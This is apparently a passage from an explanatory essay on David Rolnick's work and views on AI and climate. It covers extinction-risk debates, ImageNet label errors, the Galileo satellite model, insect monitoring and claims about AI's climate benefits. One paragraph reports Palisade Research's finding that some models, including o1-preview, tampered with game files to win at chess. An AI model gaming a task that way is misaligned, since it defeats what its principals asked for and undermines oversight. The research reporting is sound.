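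The comparison with climate policy is apt, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. Mitigation and adaptation are both necessary, but they compete for the same budgets, so governments still have to decide how much to spend on each. Bengio's stronger point is that some measures, such as auditing AI systems, would help with both sets of problems. But restricting the open release of powerful models, for example, might make a rogue AI less likely while making monopolies more likely, as Richards and colleagues pointed out.

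Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns is an empirical question that neither argument settles. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) repeated the objection, concluding that more urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources. Published less than two weeks before the Olympiad results came out, it also cited evidence that progress in AI had slowed.

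### What Rolnick has said and signed

Rolnick does not seem to have taken a public position in this dispute. He discussed the dangers of AI at some length with Lowey, but he talked only about harms from how people use it, not about extinction or loss of control. He came closest to ranking the problems in October 2023, when he told Do and Rutka that climate change was "arguably the greatest problem that humanity faces". Bengio and others had called five months earlier for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but Rolnick did not mention AI risk.

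The public lists of signatories don't settle the matter either:

- **The 2023 pause letter.** Rolnick is not among the first 833 names in the *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial copy. The letter has 31,810 signatures, so those names are under 3% of the total.
- **The 2023 statement on extinction.** His name was not among the hundreds that the Center for AI Safety displayed in October 2024.
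- **The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.** The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, has 134,015 signatures by the institute's count. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that members of Mila signed it, but there is no evidence either way about Rolnick.

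This is weak evidence of Rolnick's views. People may not sign a letter because they dislike the wording, distrust the organisers or were never asked. Richards rejected the extinction statement while supporting research on the risk. The positions of people Rolnick has worked with don't clearly indicate his own either. Max Tegmark, who helped supervise his doctorate, is president of the Future of Life Institute. Bengio and Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote his 2019 survey, signed the extinction statement, as did Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano. Other colleagues publicly objected to it.

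Working on climate change also doesn't imply that someone dismisses catastrophic risk from AI. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Rolnick chose his field because he thought his skills could be useful there, and someone can think that whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million or one in ten. His "snake oil" remark suggests that in early 2024 he expected less from AI in the near future than Bengio did. But he was talking about products sold to industry, and he did not say what much more capable systems might do.

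Later experiments have made it harder to separate present harms from loss of control. In February 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, sometimes tampered with the game's files to try to win when told to beat a strong chess program. Cheating at chess harms nobody, so the experiment is poor evidence that extinction is likely. It is better evidence for Bengio's broader worry about loss of control. He had warned Obsolete that training models to earn good feedback could lead to behaviour "very far from what we want". The experiment also doesn't fit easily among the dangers Rolnick described in 2024, where the harm came from people choosing to use AI badly, because the researchers set up the game but did not tell o1-preview to cheat.

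## His case for specialised models built with domain experts, 2022 to 2026

Rolnick complained that LLMs got too much attention. His alternative is specialised models, usually much smaller than an LLM, each built for one kind of data or task. As in 2019, he wants computer scientists to build them with domain experts, partly because models learn from examples people have labelled, and people who don't know the subject get the labels wrong.

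### Wild animals in ImageNet

ImageNet-1k is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have used for over a decade to train and rank image-recognition models. Its creators found the pictures with Google Image Search and asked members of the public to confirm the labels. Wild animals make up 27% of the dataset, but no wildlife expert helped create it.

For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick had 20 experts check the labels on 13,450 ImageNet pictures, 50 for each of the 269 wild animal categories. The pictures came from the part of ImageNet that researchers use for testing. Each expert had at least a graduate education in the group of animals they judged. Where several experts judged the same picture, the majority decided, and a tie counted in favour of the existing label. The exercise cost just under $10,000.

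The experts found that 12.3% of the pictures had the wrong label. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 categories at least half the pictures were mislabelled. Nearly all the pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered species, showed pet ferrets. In the "kit fox" category, 92% of the pictures were mislabelled, mostly because they showed the young of other fox species, which are also called kits. More than half the pictures labelled "leaf beetle" showed something else, usually another kind of beetle on a leaf.

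Even correct labels could be misleading, since 62% of the pictures labelled "jay" showed the North American blue jay, one of 49 species of jay. The United States has 8.4% of the world's bird species but 60% of those with their own ImageNet category.

The wrong animal labels alone affect about 3.3% of the test set (27% × 12.3%), which is more than the margin behind many claimed records. The errors also follow patterns, so a model trained on similar pictures may learn to label any beetle on a leaf a leaf beetle. On mislabelled images, that answer will be marked correct even though an entomologist would be marked wrong for identifying the beetle accurately.

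This is good evidence that experts catch mistakes others miss, and at a modest price. It isn't evidence about the right size for a model, because whether a model learns these mistakes depends on the quality of its labels rather than its size.

### Starting from the problem

Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) made the broader argument in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*. In the usual approach, which they call *methods-driven*, researchers design an algorithm to be as general as possible, test it on standard datasets such as ImageNet, and compare its score with those of earlier algorithms. In *application-driven* research, researchers start from a real problem and work with the people who have it to determine what the algorithm needs to do.

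Labelling land cover in satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, and a standard benchmark would score both mainly on accuracy. But a land-cover model has to run over huge areas, often on modest computers, so the amount of computation it needs matters too. Ecologists need to know how uncertain each animal identification is, because they have to include that uncertainty in their statistics.

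The test may also need to change. Researchers normally pick test examples at random from the same dataset as the training examples. On a map, a random test point may lie beside a training point, and the model will then score better than it would in a region it has never seen. Holding back whole regions for the test gives a more realistic result.

Real problems often come with few labelled examples but plenty of other knowledge, such as the laws of physics or the place where someone took a photograph. Application-driven researchers try to build this knowledge into their methods, as Rolnick did with the physics of the power grid in DC3. The resulting methods are sometimes useful for other problems too. One of the paper's examples is the Fourier neural operator, which researchers developed for equations of fluid flow and now also use to sharpen climate data and predict the properties of materials.

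Rolnick and his co-authors want both kinds of research, but they think the profession rewards only one. Reviewers at machine learning conferences ask for tests on the benchmarks they know and dismiss agriculture or healthcare as niche. They may also reject a method for being too simple, even when its simplicity makes it usable. Rolnick and his co-authors ask conferences to give each applied submission at least some reviewers who know the field. Matching reviewers to papers by keyword isn't enough, because "forests" and "energy" are also technical terms in machine learning.

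They ask universities and companies, when hiring, to accept shorter publication lists from people who spend months collecting data, and to consider reference letters from experts outside computer science. They also object to courses that only give students a clean dataset and a score to beat. They want students to take some projects from framing the problem to deployment, and to hear about jobs in the public sector as well as in technology companies.

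The authors mostly do this kind of work themselves and would benefit from these changes. They base their complaints about reviewers on common experience and give no count of good papers rejected. They also say that a random forest, an older method that combines many simple decision trees, beats the highly regarded vision transformer on many satellite problems, but they cite no comparison.

Rolnick and colleagues admit that the paper also largely leaves out who chooses the applications. Working with domain experts makes a system more likely to do its job, but doesn't make that job worthwhile. For example, an oil company that works closely with its geologists to find new deposits is also doing application-driven research.

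### Elephants and bees

In January 2026, Rolnick put the case more bluntly in his keynote at the US National Academies. One of Rolnick's slides, titled "A menagerie of AI algorithms", contrasts two kinds of AI:

| Large-scale generative AI | Classification, optimisation and prediction |
|---|---|
| Massive energy use, consolidated infrastructure | Scalable, distributed use |
| Top-down design for no particular problem | Collaborative design centred on users |
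| Some uses in areas relevant to the climate | Widely needed and used across sectors |
| Gemini, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Midjourney | Satellite data, control systems, time series, models with built-in physics |

A later slide refers to "elephants" and "bees", which are almost certainly the left and right columns. In the transcript of the second day (National Academies, *Accelerating Climate Progress with AI*, 2026), the chair expected the animals to be a common theme, and the next speaker joked about Rolnick's picture of an elephant with bee wings. The National Academies' slides list one participant's takeaway that AI designed with domain experts could be "as brilliant and busy as bees".

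Rolnick asked which algorithms could cover all the uses of AI across society. He labelled both "LLMs for everything" and "Smaller LLMs for everything" wrong approaches, so size wasn't his only objection. He also rejected adding things to LLMs, which may be what the winged elephant stood for. The approach he considered right combined "some big generative AI", lots of small, focused AI, and some tools that aren't AI, such as ordinary search, so he evidently sees a limited place for LLMs.

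### Galileo and the satellite data

His first example was the analysis of satellite data. The slide lists three approaches, with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and whether the approach helps. ChatGPT and DeepSeek have roughly a trillion parameters and get a "No". Standard vision transformers have about 100 million and get a "Somewhat". Galileo, a model from his group and its partners, has about one million and gets a "Yes".

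Tseng, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Global and Local Features in Pretrained Remote Sensing Models*, designed the Galileo model for tasks such as mapping crops and floods, where labels are expensive. The model first learns from unlabelled data on 127,155 places around the world, each about a kilometre across. The data include optical and radar images over 24 months, elevation, weather, night-time lights and population. During this training, an algorithm hides parts of the data and adjusts the model until it can predict them from the rest.

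Galileo has to recognise things of very different sizes and durations. A fishing boat may fill a few pixels and be gone by the next image, while a glacier covers kilometres and lasts for decades. The model therefore alternates between two training exercises. In one, the algorithm hides whole stretches of space or time and the model predicts a processed summary of them, which teaches it broad patterns. In the other, the algorithm hides scattered fragments and the model predicts something close to the raw pixels, which teaches it detail.

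In a trial with a small version, the broad exercise alone gave 89.5% accuracy on a land-use test and a score of 58.9 on finding debris at sea. The detailed exercise alone gave 86.9% and 71.5. Together they gave 91.0% and 67.8, the best result on land use and only slightly below the detailed exercise alone on debris.

A user then trains a small classifier on Galileo's output for each new task, which takes far fewer labels than starting from nothing. Tseng and colleagues compared three sizes of Galileo with other satellite models across many tasks and amounts of labelled data. These are some of the average rankings, where 1 would be best:

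| Model | Images | Single pixels over time |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo, largest | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| CROMA | 4.3 | n/a |
| Galileo, middle | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Galileo, smallest | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| SatMAE++ | 10.9 | n/a |
| Presto | n/a | 3.0 |

The largest Galileo model ranked first on both kinds of task, but it can't be the one with one million parameters on Rolnick's slide. It uses the standard ViT-Base design, which normally has about 86 million parameters, close to his figure for ordinary vision transformers. The one million figure probably refers to the smallest Galileo, which tied on images with SatMAE++, whose design normally has around 300 million parameters. Five rivals still ranked above the smallest Galileo, so the slide's claim of "higher accuracy" is true of the family's best model but not its smallest.

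According to the slide, Galileo also needs much less labelled data. With 1% of the labels, the largest version scored 56.6% on the land-use test, against 51.3% for the best rival, but on marine debris it scored 14.7 against CROMA's 24.4.

Tseng and colleagues did not test any LLM, so the "No" beside ChatGPT is Rolnick's judgement. That judgement is plausible for a chatbot working alone, since satellite data include radar and wavelengths that ordinary photographs don't have, but testing it would require running the comparison with current models.

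The results also favour generality more than the slide suggests. One Galileo model handles many tasks and outranked Presto, which specialises in pixels over time. This supports building a model for satellite data as a whole, which is quite different from building a separate small model for every job.

### Counting insects in the dark

Rolnick's second example was insects. They make up half of the world's biodiversity and many species are disappearing, but there are too few experts to count them, as McFarland, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Insect Identification in the Wild*, explain. Automated monitoring of moths and other night-flying insects works roughly like this:

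1. A lamp attracts insects to a pale screen, and a camera photographs them through the night.
2. A program finds each insect in the photograph and cuts out its picture.
3. A classifier compares the picture with the species it has learned, and gives a name and a level of confidence.
4. An expert checks the doubtful and unusual cases, and researchers can use the corrections to improve the classifier.

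The third step is hard because a few species are common and most are rare, different species can look almost identical, and field conditions differ from those in the training pictures. Even so, the core algorithm on Rolnick's slide is ResNet50, a standard image model from 2015 that became famous for its results on ImageNet. His insect work therefore relies on the methods-driven research he criticises. In the slides, he also calls software and "human capacity" essential.

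In 2025, his group took its algorithms to the high-altitude rainforest of Panama. He told Branswell that the computer scientists and entomologists found about 2,000 species there, and that "1,000 of them are probably new to science." The 1,000 figure is an early estimate, and taxonomists have to examine and describe a species before it counts as new. Both figures cover the whole team's finds, and he did not say how many of the species the algorithm had picked out. In the same interview, he said that subject experts still have to identify rare species and interpret the data.

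New species are a problem for an ordinary classifier because it can only choose from a list of known species. It gives each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1, so a moth that nobody has described still gets a name. The classifier can be set to answer "unknown" when the highest probability is low, but it will still misname a new moth that closely resembles a known one, because it will give the known species a high probability.

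Researchers call this task open-set recognition. Rolnick presented it as the frontier of the insect work and cited Open-Insect, a 2025 benchmark. According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), a paper that introduces a species-discovery test for frontier models, Open-Insect includes a test set of species that are probably undescribed. *TerraIncognita* points out that models trained on images and text from across the internet are also biased towards the names on the list they receive.

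Progress since then has been quick. In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to recognise the boundary around each known species, using extra species that aren't on the list. On Open-Insect's Central American data, the model scored an AUROC of 98.4%, which means it gives a random unknown insect a higher "unknown" score than a random known one 98.4% of the time.

Experts would still have plenty to check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographed insects are undescribed, and a system flags 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the known insects. It would flag 95 undescribed insects and 495 known ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. The 1% rate of undescribed insects is made up and may be too low for a Panamanian rainforest, where a much larger share of the flags would then be right.

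### Could a general model do the job anyway?

The classic objection to Rolnick's approach is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a computer scientist, argued that building human knowledge into AI helps at first, but that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually perform better. LLMs have since become the best-known example. Galileo fits both views, because its design includes knowledge of satellite data and its largest version performs best.

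Rolnick's rejection of adding things to LLMs looks like the weakest part of the keynote. An LLM that can write and run code could download Galileo, train a classifier on a farmer's labels and explain the resulting map, without reading radar images itself. The small model would still do the specialist work, and the farmer wouldn't need to hire a programmer. The cost of running an LLM of a given ability has fallen steeply, so the objection that using a very large model for this might be wasteful gets weaker with time.

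Such a system would replace the computer scientist in Rolnick's partnership before it replaced the ecologist. Someone would still have to know whether the map is right, which may mean visiting the field, and whether anyone needs it. His case for domain experts therefore seems stronger than his case against general models.

### Who controls the models

AI capabilities are concentrated when a few organisations control the models, computing power and expertise that everyone else depends on. One slide in Rolnick's keynote puts "consolidated infra." opposite "distributed use", but that is too little to base a theory on. His papers add a few remarks. The 2022 climate framework warned that scarce expertise could shift power to large private organisations. Luccioni and Rolnick cite research showing that power over datasets is concentrated in the institutions that create them. In 2024, he and his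 co-authors worried about "monolithic patterns of innovation", but they meant too many researchers chasing the same idea.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google fired in 2020, makes a fuller argument in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026). She thinks the pursuit of "one giant model" stifles cheaper approaches, and wants local organisations to curate their own data and build small models. Rolnick has similar preferences, but he argues mainly from what works for users.

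Small models make it easier to work independently. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a user would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. A model with one million parameters takes up a few megabytes at most, about as much as a photograph. Tseng and colleagues trained each Galileo model on a single chip and published the models, code and training data.

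But they gathered that data through Google Earth Engine, so even a small model can depend on a large company. Conversely, Rolnick puts DeepSeek in his "consolidated" column, although anyone can download its models and run them on their own or rented hardware. Open release lets more people use large models, but few organisations can afford to train one.

### 154 claims about AI and the climate

A month after the keynote, the clean-energy analyst Ketan Joshi published evidence for Rolnick's view that tackling climate change mostly doesn't require large generative models. His advocacy report *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions, drawn from eight sources including the IEA, Microsoft, Google and the study by Stern and his co-authors.

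Of these claims, 150 (97%) were about what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as forecasting and image recognition. The other four were about general-purpose generative tools, all from one 2023 Microsoft document. One was that an AI assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which is not really a climate benefit. Joshi found no case where a tool like ChatGPT had led to substantial, verifiable emissions cuts.

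Joshi quotes a social media post in which Rolnick said he was tired of the "sales pitch" that AI uses a lot of energy but also helps the climate. Rolnick wrote that the AI that helps is generally different from the AI that uses the energy, and added, "We can have the former without the latter".

The 97% is a share of claims, not of emissions saved, and "traditional" includes some narrow generative tools, such as a chatbot trained only on UN climate reports. The sources also date from 2023 to 2025, so they don't cover newer general models. Still, several come from companies that sell generative AI and had good reason to advertise its benefits, so the lack of examples suggests there were few to report.

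Joshi also found that only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Google's 5–10% estimate of AI's climate benefits came from a 2021 blog post by a consultancy, which based the figure on its "experience with clients". The IEA's example of a cruise company cutting its fuel use by 5% came from a website with no named authors. Nearly all the claims were about the kind of AI Rolnick favours, so most of the benefits that companies and institutions attribute to it also lack good evidence.
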